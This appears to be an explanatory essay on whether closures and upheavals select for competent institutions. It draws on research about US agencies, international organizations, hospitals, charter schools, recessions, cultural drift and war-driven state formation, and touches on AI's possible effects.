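| Situation | Yearly risk of closure, compared with an otherwise similar agency | Study |
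|---|---|---|
| The president is not from the party that held the presidency at the agency's founding | 1.6 times | Carpenter and Lewis |
| One party controlled the presidency and Congress at the founding, and the other party controls both now | about 3.5 times | Carpenter and Lewis |
| The same party holds the presidency and Congress | 1.6 times | Carpenter and Lewis |
| The federal budget balance is $102 billion higher (in 1995 dollars) | about 1.5 times | Carpenter and Lewis |
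| Congress created the agency by statute, instead of the president by executive order | 0.35 times | Carpenter and Lewis |
| The agency's budget is in the smallest quarter | 3.2 times | Boin and colleagues |
| The agency's founders gave it an end date or a finite task | 2.7 times | Boin and colleagues |

A change of party in the House of Representatives had no clear effect by itself. Agencies founded under one party were at the highest risk of closure when the other party then won both the presidency and Congress, because the new president and Congress could agree to undo their opponents' work.

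Party conflict can't explain every closure. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress had ended 83% of the New Deal organizations that closed, although Democrats had also founded them. Some of these organizations had finished their work. The eight relief organizations, for example, lasted about eight years on average, while the others lasted 31. In Britain, ministers closed their predecessors' agencies, and a predecessor can belong to the same party. New leaders may want to distinguish themselves from their predecessors regardless of party.

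### Learning about an agency from its failures

Carpenter and Lewis also offer a theory more favorable to the hopeful argument. In their model, a politician can't directly observe how good an agency is, so she uses occasional scandals and disasters to estimate how often it fails or defies her. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so she waits for more evidence even after closure begins to look worthwhile. An agency that rarely fails may never give her enough reason to close it.

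The model predicts that the risk of closure starts near zero, rises as evidence accumulates and then falls. The peak at about five years in Carpenter and Lewis's data fits this prediction, and it remained after they allowed for changes of party. But other processes could produce the same curve. The model also predicts that closures tend to follow visible failures, which would be a more direct test, but Carpenter and Lewis left this for later research. They do give the example of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had supervised the lenders that failed in the savings and loan crisis. Congress abolished it in 1989 and divided its duties among other bodies.

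Even if politicians do learn in this way, rare events are a poor guide to competence. Suppose a weak agency has a 6% chance of a visible disaster each year and a competent one has a 2% chance, and Congress closes every agency that has a disaster in its first ten years. Congress would then close only 46% of the weak agencies, along with 18% of the competent ones. If there were equal numbers of each at the start, over a quarter of the agencies closed would be competent.

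Disobedience and failure are also equivalent in the model, because both harm the politician. A statistics office that publishes embarrassing figures could therefore face the same risk of closure as one that publishes wrong figures.

Carpenter and Lewis predicted that governments would close fewer agencies when deficits are large, because closing an agency costs money at first. The government has to pay severance, move programmes elsewhere and compensate the agency's supporters. As predicted, they found that closures were more common when the budget was closer to surplus, even though politicians usually present closures as a way to save money.

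The effect of the budget is less certain than the effect of party change. A government with money to spare may found large new agencies that absorb older ones, as when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four law enforcement bodies. When Carpenter and Lewis accounted for the number of agencies founded each year, the effect of the budget shrank and was no longer statistically significant in one of their three main models. Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that tight budgets force governments to weed out agencies.

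### Legal protection

An agency's founders can protect it by limiting the president's power over it. Congress may create the agency by statute, give its leaders fixed terms, require that they come from both parties, or let it bypass the White House's budget review. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether agencies with such protections last longer.

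He expected protected agencies to last longer, for two reasons. Some protections make closure harder, since only another statute can normally end an agency that a statute created. The others keep the agency's policies close to what Congress wants. A new president can change policy abruptly, while the political center of Congress shifts slowly, so an agency that presidents can't easily redirect is less likely to displease the legislators who decide whether to close it.

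The results broadly agree. Holding other features constant, the estimates imply that a statute lengthened an agency's typical life by about 60%, a requirement for party balance roughly tripled it, and exemption from the normal budget review roughly quadrupled it. Fixed terms had a smaller and less certain effect. Agencies that regulate had about a 48% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for others.

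A commission without these protections, however, lasted only about half as long as an agency with a single head. Lewis notes that many reports have criticized commissions as slow and inefficient, which may make them easier targets. If the criticism is fair, their shorter survival is one sign of selection for competence in his results. But a commission with fixed terms and party balance lasted longer than an ordinary agency, so legal protection could outweigh a reputation for slowness.

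Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies or performance, and he assumed that the protected agencies' policies stay closer to Congress. A central bank or safety regulator may do better work when politicians can't interfere, in which case legal protection would favour competence indirectly. But it protects badly run agencies just as well. Lewis worried more that, because protected agencies outlast the others, presidents gradually end up with a government they can't easily manage.

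### Does adapting in advance help an agency survive?

Two studies directly test ideas from organizational ecology on the same 142 independent US agencies. These agencies, such as the Postal Service, are outside the cabinet departments. By the end of 2011, 74 had ended. Only eight of the 74 merged with another body, became part of a larger one or were replaced by a similar one.

In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) asked whether agencies that adapt survive longer, as many public administration scholars assume, or die sooner, as the theory of structural inertia predicts. They measured adaptation by counting the purposes each agency added to or removed from its mission statement between successive editions of the government's official manual. Agencies changed their missions in only about 7% of years. Forty-two never did so, while 13 made changes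 at least 20 times.

Boin and colleagues found that changing an agency's mission had no clear effect on its survival overall, but that the timing of the change relative to laws affecting the agency mattered. If an agency had changed its mission two years before such a law, its risk of closure was about four times as high as otherwise. The risk was almost nine times as high if the change came in the same year as the law, and almost 90% lower if it came two years after. Independent agencies closed at an average rate of about 1.5% a year, so four times that rate would be about 6%.

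Boin and colleagues suggest that an agency that changes before anyone has asked it to may attract political attention and look as if it has problems. If they are right, the safest course is to wait for the legislature and then follow its instructions. During rapid technological change, this incentive would be unfortunate because it would discourage regulators from preparing for new kinds of AI systems before Congress acts, making their response late.

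However, these estimates are imprecise. Only about 1% of the yearly observations involved a change ahead of legislation, and the standard errors imply that the fourfold figure could plausibly be a factor of 1.6 to 10. The finding on late changes is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to almost none.

The definition of "early" is also a problem. A change counts as early only if a law about the agency followed, which excludes agencies that updated their missions and faced no such law afterward. An agency that expects hostile legislation may also rewrite its mission to save itself. In either case, the trouble that led to the law could explain both the change and the closure.

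Mission statements are a rough measure of adaptation, since an agency can adopt new methods without changing its statement, or rewrite the statement and carry on as before. Boin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not measure political support or performance. They cite mixed evidence on whether adaptation improves performance. One study found that adaptability made agencies modestly more effective, while another found that organizational change made Texas school districts perform worse.

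### Crowding among agencies

The second study, *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018), examines density dependence, the effect of the number of agencies on their risk of closure. Its premise is that even agencies with no rivals in their own field compete for money and political support. The number of independent agencies varied between 47 and 75. As the theory predicts, the risk of closure fell as the number rose to 66 and increased beyond that point, by 19% for a 10% rise in the number of agencies. The number reached 66 in 1973 and never fell below it again.

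The risk of closure was concentrated among agencies whose founding president had left office, whichever party the new president came from. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues suggest that the founding president protects a young agency, which then loses that protection before it has built a reputation or allies. James and colleagues found something similar about British ministers.

The estimate for this group is hard to believe, though. It implies that an increase from 70 to 75 agencies would make the risk of closure 23 times as high once the founder had gone. A simpler model in the same paper, which doesn't separate agencies by whether the founder is still in office, implies an increase of only about 35%. Since almost nine in ten of the yearly observations come from after the founder's term, the two figures should be much closer. With only 74 closures in the data, an elaborate model can easily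 produce extreme results.

The basic pattern is also uncertain. The number of agencies stayed high after 1973, so the estimated effect of crowding may partly reflect other changes in American politics since then. If agencies were competing mainly for federal money, those with their own income should have been safer. The estimate for public corporations suggests they were safer, but it is too imprecise to establish this.

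If crowding matters and a government founds many new bodies to deal with AI, more of its young agencies might fail, including good ones.

### What ends international organizations

States can leave an international organization that serves them badly, whereas a national agency can't lose its country to a rival. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, found that organizations with more members were less likely to die. She warns that membership could be a proxy for effectiveness, because an organization that benefits its members may attract more of them. If effectiveness does help organizations survive, that would be some of the best support for the hopeful argument that rapid change selects for more competent institutions, but an organization can also have many members because it asks little of them.

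She identifies external shocks, such as wars and geopolitical upheavals, as a leading immediate cause of organizations closing. These shocks were most dangerous for organizations that were young or small or lacked a central structure. But the same shock can affect similar organizations very differently. In 1936, Germany withdrew from the agreements behind the international commissions that managed the Rhine, Danube, Elbe and Oder rivers. The Danube, Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, while the Rhine commission still operates and is now the oldest international organization.

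Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, dispute the importance of shocks. In a sample of 150 organizations, they found that neither wars between members nor economic crises explained which ones died. Flexible rules, which governments often negotiate to cope with surprises, made no difference either. Only the size of the secretariat clearly mattered. Organizations with large staffs were less likely to die, perhaps because the staff can campaign for survival and find new work for the organization.

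Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Debre and Dijkstra treat replacement by a successor separately from death, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts both as terminations. Debre and Dijkstra also tested the effect of wars between an organization's own members, whereas Eilstrup-Sangiovanni considers upheavals across the whole international system. Neither result shows whether the surviving organizations are better. Powerful states may give large staffs to the organizations they already value, and a large staff can keep an organization going whether or not it is useful.

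The evidence on whether having more tasks protects an organization is also mixed. An organization with many tasks can shift to another when one loses its purpose. Yet scientific and standard-setting bodies, whose tasks are often narrow, have lower death rates than most organizations. Security organizations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. This may be because governments disagree less about measurement standards than about alliances.

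### The US cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration made the largest recent attempt to close and shrink US agencies, and presented it as a campaign against waste. According to the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, about 317,000 employees left the government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined.

The administration cut the US Agency for International Development (USAID) most, cancelling more than 80% of its programmes, and in July 2025 the State Department took over what remained. In March 2025, the president ordered seven mostly small bodies, including those for museums and libraries, labour mediation and homelessness, to cut everything the law did not require. That month, the Department of Education announced plans to halve its staff. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees before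 a court intervened.

In some ways, these choices match the earlier research. Small agencies were again easy targets. USAID began under an executive order in 1961 and had for decades faced proposals to merge it into the State Department. A statute established the Department of Education, so the president could not abolish it without Congress. But the statute did much less to protect the department's staff, and a study that counts only closures would miss the staff losses.

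Legal protection also looked weaker in 2025 than in Lewis's data. That year the president dismissed Democratic members of several commissions before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued.

Political reputation helps to explain which agencies the administration cut. In February 2025, the political scientist Adam Bonica compared early layoffs with an older survey in which federal executives had rated each agency's ideology. The administration was much more likely to lay off staff at agencies with a liberal reputation. His data covered only the first weeks. The administration could argue that voters had elected it to shrink those agencies, which would make the cuts democratic but would not show that they selected for competence. In the same survey, which Lewis helped to run, the executives also rated the skill of each agency's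 workforce. Researchers could use those ratings to test whether agencies with more skilled staff were less likely to have layoffs.

Available evidence suggests that good performance offered little protection from cuts. In early 2025, federal agencies dismissed about 25,000 recently hired or promoted employees, often with standard letters that cited poor performance. A federal judge, William Alsup, found that this reason was a sham. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of the year. In June, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent watchdog within the service, reported this loss and called the 2025 tax filing season one of the most successful in recent memory.

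Meanwhile, the agencies closest to the president's priorities grew. Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion in extra funding in July 2025, and by January 2026 the government said the agency had more than doubled its number of officers.

Many of the employees who left had accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign. Such offers cut staff quickly, but the weakest employees aren't necessarily the ones who leave, because people who can easily find another job have the most reason to accept. An agency that survives the cuts may therefore be less competent than before.

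DOGE, which led much of the cutting, did not last long either. The president created it by executive order and set its main work to end in July 2026. By November 2025, it no longer existed as a central organization, according to the head of the Office of Personnel Management.

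## Whether shocks and fast change make selection favour better performers

The best evidence that selection can favour competence comes from factories, hospitals and schools, where better performers tend to grow relative to the rest. These fields often have performance records that most public agencies lack. The evidence supports optimism about governing institutions only if they share the conditions that made selection work in these fields, or if rapid change can make up for the conditions they lack.

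### Factories, hospitals and schools

Economists usually measure a factory's productivity by comparing the value of its sales with the labour, materials and equipment it uses. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, pointed out that this measure mixes efficiency with price. Suppose one bakery makes 110 loaves per hour of work and sells them at 90 cents each, while another makes 100 and sells them at $1. The first takes in $99 per hour and the second $100, so the less efficient bakery looks slightly more productive.

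To separate efficiency from demand, they studied US factories that made near-identical products, such as concrete, ice and white bread, and for which they had data on quantities as well as revenues. The more efficient factories tended to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a factory survive, and earlier studies had understated both effects by measuring them together. Those studies had also underestimated the efficiency of new factories, which charged less than established ones. But demand mattered more for survival than efficiency did. A factory with loyal customers or no rival nearby could outlast a more efficient one.

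Many economists expected even less selection among hospitals, because patients know little about quality and insurance pays most of the bill. Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues tested this in *Health Care Exceptionalism?* (2016), using data on older Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. They estimated each hospital's 30-day survival rate for heart attack patients, adjusting for differences in the patients' health. In 2008, a hospital with a survival rate one percentage point higher than another in the same region had about 17% more heart attack patients. Over the next two years, its patient numbers grew about 1.5 percentage points faster.

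Large hospitals might be better because their doctors get more practice. However, the link between quality and patient numbers was stronger among patients who transferred from another hospital than among those who came through the emergency room. Transferred patients, or the relatives and doctors who decide for them, have more chance to choose a hospital, so the choice of better hospitals probably explains part of the link.

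The patients' choices rewarded only some kinds of performance. Hospitals that scored better on patient surveys, which covered things like quiet rooms and nurses' communication, did not attract more patients. Hospitals that used more staff and equipment to get the same results did not lose patients, since the patients weren't paying. Patients also weighed quality against distance, and Chandra and colleagues estimated that the average heart attack patient would travel only 1.8 miles further for a survival rate one percentage point higher.

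They also worked out how much these choices contributed to progress. Between 1996 and 2008, 30-day survival after a heart attack rose by 3.9 percentage points. About 77% of the rise came from hospitals getting better at treating the patients they already had. The other 23% came from reallocation, meaning the movement of patients between hospitals:

| Source of the rise in heart attack survival | Share of the rise |
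|---|---|
| Hospitals improved, holding their share of patients fixed | 77% |
| Hospitals that improved also gained patients | 16% |
| Better hospitals entered | 5% |
| Worse hospitals left | 2% |

Reallocation explained less of the smaller gains for heart failure (18%) and pneumonia (6%).

Under the Price equation, the first two rows of the heart attack figures, about 93% of the rise, would instead count as adaptation, because the equation weights each hospital's improvement by its later size. Selection in the strict sense would be little more than the 2% from departures, and some of those "departures" were hospitals that simply treated too few heart attacks to stay in the data. The prospect of gaining patients may still have encouraged hospitals to improve, in which case competition worked mainly by changing existing hospitals, with very little replacement.

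Charter schools fit the hopeful argument better. Outside organizations run these publicly funded schools under a contract with the state, with few restrictions on whom they hire. In *The Evolution of Charter School Quality*, Baude, Casey and colleagues (2018) followed charter schools in Texas from 2001 to 2011. They judged each school by comparing its pupils' scores with those of pupils elsewhere who had similar earlier results, behaviour and backgrounds.

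In 2001, the median charter school was about 0.4 standard deviations behind the median traditional public school in mathematics, and by 2011 the gap was less than half that. The average charter school gained 0.25 standard deviations on traditional schools over the decade. Schools that stayed open throughout gained only 0.14, so much of the improvement must have come from some schools closing and new ones opening. The schools that closed had been more than half a standard deviation behind on average, whether the operator gave up or the state intervened. The schools that opened after 2001 were far better than those that closed. According to Education Next's *The Evolution of the Charter School Market*, a 2013 study of 16 states also attributed charter schools' gains largely to the closure of poor performers.

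So within ten years, weak public bodies can close more often than good ones, and better ones can replace them. Two findings make the Texas study less encouraging about periods of upheaval. Baude and colleagues found little sign that the better operators were more likely to open additional schools. They also attributed about 17% of the sector's gain in mathematics to greater stability, as pupils changed schools less often. In 2001, about half of charter pupils were new to their school, and the disruption held back both them and their classmates.

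### The conditions that made selection work

Customers, patients and parents could all go elsewhere, and the money went with them. Texas paid charter schools according to attendance, and the schools had no local tax revenue to fall back on. Their results could also be compared, because every pupil in the state sat the same tests. New schools could open fairly easily. In 2001 Texas capped charters at 215, but an organization in good standing could add schools under a charter it already held, and the number of schools roughly doubled over the decade. The state could revoke a failing school's charter without passing a law.

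Most governing institutions don't meet these conditions. They have no rivals and few comparable results, and statutes often protect them from closure. City permit offices and state licensing boards come closer because people can compare them and sometimes move, though few people would move because of a slow permit office.

Giving users a choice can also make a governing institution worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US lenders could choose between several federal supervisors by changing the type of licence they held, and the supervisors depended on fees from the lenders they oversaw. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The office also supervised IndyMac and Washington Mutual, two of the largest lenders to fail in 2008. Congress abolished it in 2010, as it had abolished its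 predecessor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. The office gained business by pleasing the firms it supervised, while borrowers and taxpayers bore much of the cost of lax supervision.

Patients want to survive and most parents want their children to learn, so their interests are close to the public purpose of hospitals and schools, but a regulated firm's interests often differ from the purpose of its regulator. Selection worked in Texas because the state had set a common test, tied funding to attendance and given officials the power to close schools. A government could do the same for some of its own agencies, but that would be deliberate design, whereas the hopeful argument assumes that selection happens unaided.

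### Do recessions clear out weak firms?

Upheaval might still help if it makes an existing process of selection stricter. The best-known version of this idea is the theory that recessions are "cleansing". It goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour modelled it formally in 1994. In good times, firms with outdated equipment can cover their costs. When demand falls, these firms are the first to make losses, and their closure frees workers and capital for more productive firms.

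In Caballero and Hammour's own model, a recession can also protect established firms, because falling demand can discourage new firms from opening. If enough of them stay away, the established firms face less competition and can survive with their old equipment. The cleansing effect is therefore weaker when a recession mostly keeps new firms out than when it mostly closes old ones.

The evidence from the United States is mixed. In *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger found that in the downturns before 2007, resources moved between producers faster than in normal times, and these movements raised productivity more. In the Great Recession of 2007–09, reallocation slowed, and what remained did less for productivity than in earlier recessions. This was the deepest US recession since the 1930s, so a larger shock did not bring stricter selection.

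One plausible reason is that the Great Recession began with a banking crisis. When credit is scarce, a firm's survival depends on how much cash it has and how badly it needs to borrow. A young, productive, fast-growing firm may need more credit than an old, inefficient one that owns its buildings. Min Ouyang has described a related "scarring" effect, in which recessions close young firms before anyone, including their owners, learns how good they would have become. Young public bodies face a similar danger if a crisis comes before they have time to show results.

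Lenders can also keep weak firms in business. After Japanese share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, large banks went on lending to firms with little hope of repaying, because admitting the losses could have left the banks with less capital than regulators required. Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap looked for these "zombie" firms among publicly traded companies by checking which ones paid less interest than even the safest borrowers should have paid. Before 1993, no more than about 15% of firms met this test, but from the mid-1990s more than a quarter did. By holding on to workers and customers, the zombies reduced the profits that healthy firms could earn, and healthy firms in the worst-affected industries invested less and hired fewer people.

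The funders of public agencies have similar motives. A minister who closes a failing agency has to admit that the earlier spending was wasted, and can put that off by funding the agency for another year. Ministers are most tempted to do this in a crisis, when they have the least time to build a replacement. This fits Carpenter and Lewis's tentative finding that closures are rarer when money is tight.

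The end of communism was a far larger shock than any recession. Chandra and colleagues cite research which found that in some former Soviet bloc countries in the early 1990s, more productive manufacturers were no larger than less productive ones, or were even smaller. Central planners had set the sizes of these firms, so the finding mostly describes what the new market economies inherited. But it also shows that a shock of that size did not quickly sort good firms from bad ones, because that took functioning markets, which people had to build.

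### When results become harder to compare

Fast change can weaken selection even where funders want to reward good work, because it makes good work harder to recognize. Chandra and colleagues combined three years of results for each hospital and left out those with fewer than 25 patients for a condition, since a small hospital can have a very good or bad year by chance. They then adjusted each hospital's estimate towards the average, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. If an agency's work changes every year, it never has three years of comparable results to combine.

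Suppose an agency's score each year is the sum of its competence and luck, and that both vary equally between agencies. If a minister closes the lowest-scoring tenth, the closed agencies' competence is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. If rapid change doubles the spread of luck, their competence is only about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and closing the same number of agencies, with the same disruption, raises the survivors' average competence by about a third less.

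A shock can also make differences in competence more visible. Two health departments may look alike in a quiet year, but an epidemic may show that only one of them can trace infections. If a shock doubles both the spread in performance scores due to competence and the spread due to luck, the scores are as informative about competence as before. If the spread due to luck grows by less, they are more informative. This supports the hopeful argument, and it is most likely to hold when many agencies face the same shock at the same time, and less likely when each faces a different problem or when an agency has no counterpart to compare it with.

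Texas introduced a harder test in 2003. Baude and colleagues could not use scores from before and after the change to measure absolute progress, so they compared schools only with others in the same year. Charter school openings then sped up after 2004 and jumped in 2007. Charter schools kept improving, but from about the middle of the decade the quality of the school that a typical charter pupil attended rose more slowly, because more pupils were in new schools with no record for parents to judge. When Baude and colleagues left out schools in their first year, the gap between the two trends almost disappeared, so parents had not stopped choosing good schools.

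### When the target moves

Selection also takes time, and a change in conditions can undo its effects. Elster raised this objection to Friedman's claim about firms, and some invented numbers illustrate how much it could matter for agencies.

Suppose a country has many agencies that license new products. Half are careful and examine each product at length before allowing it. The other half are quick, allowing most products immediately and monitoring them afterwards. For the first ten years, products are few and dangerous, which suits the careful agencies. Then products become numerous and change every month, which suits the quick ones. Each year, 2% of the agencies suited to current conditions close, as does a larger share of the rest. New agencies are careful or quick in the same proportions as the survivors. This assumption favours selection because it lets each year's results build on the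 last.

| Yearly closures among unsuited agencies | Share suited to conditions after 10 years | Just after conditions change | After 20 years | After 20 years if conditions had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 88% | 12% | 50% | 98% |

Unsuited agencies close at three times the rate of suited ones in the first row and at ten times the rate in the second. In both rows, half of the country's agencies are suited to current conditions after twenty years, the same share as at the start. Stricter selection brings a larger gain in the first decade but leaves the country much worse off when conditions change, because almost all the quick agencies are gone by then. The average share of suited agencies over the whole period is about half in both rows.

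The example leaves out agencies that can handle either kind of product. Suppose these adaptable agencies close at 3% a year whatever the conditions. If unsuited agencies close at 6% a year, about 54% of the adaptable agencies survive the twenty years, compared with 44% of the careful ones and 44% of the quick ones. If each kind made up a third of the agencies at the start, the adaptable ones would make up 38% at the end. Had conditions stayed the same throughout, a larger share of the careful agencies than of the adaptable ones would have survived.

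So fast change can favour general competence over narrow skill, as Hannan and Freeman's work on generalists also suggests. In this example, the adaptable agencies gain about five percentage points in two decades, but only if they close less often than the average for the other two kinds, which is about 4% a year. At 5% a year they would lose share, and they could well close that often if their reserve capacity looks like waste.

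### When old skills lose their value

New technology can also make an organization's skills worthless, however good they were. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* describes a 1986 paper in which Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied major technological breaks in the cement, airline and minicomputer industries. Established firms usually introduced the breaks that built on what existing firms knew, and these made their industries more stable. New firms usually introduced the breaks that required new skills and knowledge, and these brought more turbulence.

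When a sudden change makes old skills obsolete, past performance stops predicting future performance. A regulator that read paper applications well for forty years may be no better prepared to examine an AI system than one that read them badly. If an upheaval closed the weaker regulator, the survivor would still lack the skills it needed. In some fields, AI might instead build on existing skills. A tax inspector who knows how people hide income could become much more effective with software that searches millions of returns.

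Firms can keep their market even after their skills become obsolete. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of two technological breaks in cancer drug discovery, refers to the "complementary assets" that help them do so. A drug company with an outdated laboratory, for example, may still have factories, a sales force and experience with regulators. The study mainly argues that researchers need to ask whether an established firm can get access to the new skills, as well as whether its old ones have lost their value.

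Public agencies have stronger assets of this kind than almost any firm, since the law gives them their powers and often a monopoly, so they are likely to survive a break that makes their skills obsolete. But they often struggle to acquire new skills, because civil service pay is far below what AI companies offer and hiring can take many months. This suggests that an agency would usually keep its position but lose its competence, unless the government changes how it hires or buys in expertise.

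### Early evidence from firms that use AI

If AI were already replacing weak organizations with better ones, the change would probably appear first among firms, where the conditions for selection are best. Tania Babina and colleagues studied US firms from 2010 to 2018 and measured their investment in AI by how many employees had AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, staff and market value, mostly by developing new products. Most of this growth occurred in firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. This shift towards established leaders is some evidence of selection, but not of newcomers displacing old firms.

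Those data end before chatbots and coding agents, which are much cheaper for a small firm to adopt. In one striking case since then, Chegg, a US company that sells homework help, lost many of its users to chatbots, and in October 2025 it announced that it would cut about 45% of its staff. Chegg lost users because its whole kind of service lost value, not because it was worse than other homework companies, much as in Tushman and Anderson's account of technological breaks that make existing skills obsolete.

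Figures for new firms are harder to interpret. Americans filed more than five million applications to start a business each year from 2021 to 2024, compared with about 3.5 million in 2019. But the jump came in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. Most applications also never lead to a firm with employees. To test the hopeful argument, researchers would need to know whether firms that were better run before AI tools arrived have since outgrown their competitors by a wider margin than before, which a rise in openings and closings can't show.

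### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that change is already too fast for selection to keep whole cultures well adapted. In his view, humanity owes its success less to individual intelligence than to people copying useful behaviour from one another over thousands of years. This process keeps a culture well adapted only if there is enough variety to choose from and enough pressure against what works badly, relative to how fast the surroundings change and how much the culture changes for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

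Hanson thinks all of these have moved in the wrong direction. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed him, quotes his account. In his account, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture that elites share across the world. Wealth, health and peace mean that "cultures hardly ever die anymore". The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a society last. Hanson calls the result drift, and his main example is falling birth rates.

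Hanson thinks technology and business practices still evolve well, because one person or firm can try something new without waiting for everyone else. He thinks drift is a problem for norms and arrangements that people can only change together. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which he compared these norms and arrangements with the features that define a species, and argued that competition between cultures matters more than change within them.

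Most governing institutions are the kind Hanson worries about. A firm can try a new way of approving loans next week, but a country has only one system of drug approval, and governments often copy each other's laws. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that people increasingly inherit general principles instead of specific habits, and have to infer those principles from examples. Errors in these inferences might cancel out if everyone drew on different examples, but people tend to draw on the same films, songs and historical events. Similarly, many governments could draw the same wrong lesson from one famous success.

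Hanson predicts that populations will shrink, that innovation will stop within 50 to 100 years, and that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually replace today's dominant culture. His interviewer thinks the weakest step in this argument is the one from shrinking populations to the end of innovation. That step relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation depend much less on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

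Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going with fewer people, but doubts that it will arrive in time. His doubt now looks too pessimistic, since even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts mostly expect such AI by about 2050. But AI would not restore variety or selection between cultures, and it could speed up the change they must keep up with.

Another objection is that "drift" may not be the right word. In biology, genetic drift is random, but the changes Hanson describes often have a direction, because activists, companies and politicians push for them. They may be better understood as selection at a lower level, in which ideas spread because they win status or votes for individuals, even if they harm society. If so, more selection pressure of the same kind would make matters worse, and the remedy would be rules that bring individual rewards closer to the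 common good.

Hanson also judges a culture by whether it will last and spread, which is a test of fitness rather than competence. A country with a low birth rate may have honest courts and an excellent health service, while a culture certain to outlast it may have neither. His argument gives a reason to doubt that today's institutions are well adapted just because they exist. But it does not follow that stronger selection between cultures would produce better government, especially if that selection came from famines and wars, as it used to.

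## Selection among whole governments through war and elections

The oldest argument that selection improves government concerns war. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. "War made the state, and the state made war," he wrote in 1975, and he developed the idea in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). As armies grew, rulers needed more money to pay for them, so they had to count their subjects, assess property, hire tax collectors and bargain with whoever held the wealth. Rulers who managed this could field larger armies and take land from those who couldn't. On Tilly's account, centuries of war produced modern administrations, though few rulers set out to build them.

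Poland-Lithuania is the usual example of a state that failed this test. Any single deputy could block everything that a session of its parliament had agreed, so the government struggled to raise taxes or a large army. Russia, Prussia and Austria took its territory in three steps between 1772 and 1795. The timing complicates the example, because these neighbours had tolerated a weak Poland for decades and eliminated it when it began to improve. In 1791 Polish reformers adopted a constitution that abolished the single-deputy veto, and Russia invaded the following year to overturn it.

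Hendrik Spruyt gave war a smaller role in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). In late medieval Europe, territorial states such as France existed alongside Italian city-states and the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns. A king of France could standardize coinage and sign treaties that bound everyone in his territory. The League had no fixed borders and could not make its towns keep an agreement, so kings preferred to deal with other kings. Some towns and lords copied the territorial state, and others joined one. The territorial state therefore spread partly through recognition and imitation, sometimes without conquest.

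### Did war weed out badly run states?

Scott Abramson tested the military argument in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) by mapping the borders of European states from 1100 to 1790. If changes in warfare favoured large states, small ones should have dwindled as armies and artillery became more expensive. Abramson found that small states thrived throughout the period, especially where there were many towns, because the towns' wealth helped these states stay independent. Much of the decline that Tilly described must therefore have come after 1790, when Napoleon's conquests and the unification of Germany and Italy removed most of the small states in about eighty years.

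Abramson's finding is evidence against the idea that Europe's wars steadily sorted states by their ability to fight. It doesn't show that badly governed states survived, because a small trading republic could easily be better run than a large kingdom.

J. C. Sharman makes a more general objection in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that war rarely weeds out ineffective organizations, because that would require them to be destroyed often and for similar reasons. Most states that lose a war survive it. Victory also depends on allies, money, disease, geography and luck, so even the winners have trouble working out which of their practices helped.

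The German army's skill did not save the state it served in the Second World War. Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, cite estimates that 100 German soldiers were as effective as about 120 British or American soldiers, or 200 Soviet ones, after allowing for differences in numbers, supplies and air power. One military historian attributed this mainly to the German general staff, which had learned more from the First World War than its rivals had, although Germany lost that war. Germany then lost again, to enemies with more soldiers and supplies. Other historians dispute the estimates, and a competent government would not have fought all those enemies at once.

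War does not reliably lead governments to build better administrations either. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), Miguel Centeno studied Latin America after independence, where governments often paid for wars by borrowing and taxing imports. They could do so without building the apparatus for taxing their own citizens, and many came out of their wars deep in debt, with administrations no stronger than before.

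### How often states die

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that had existed at some time since 1816, 66 died, 50 of them violently. If all 207 existed for an average of 60 to 80 years within the period, the death rate was about 0.4% to 0.5% a year, close to the rates for old US agencies and major international organizations.

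Fazal found that states between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Location is a poor basis for selecting competent governments, since a country can't change its location by governing well.

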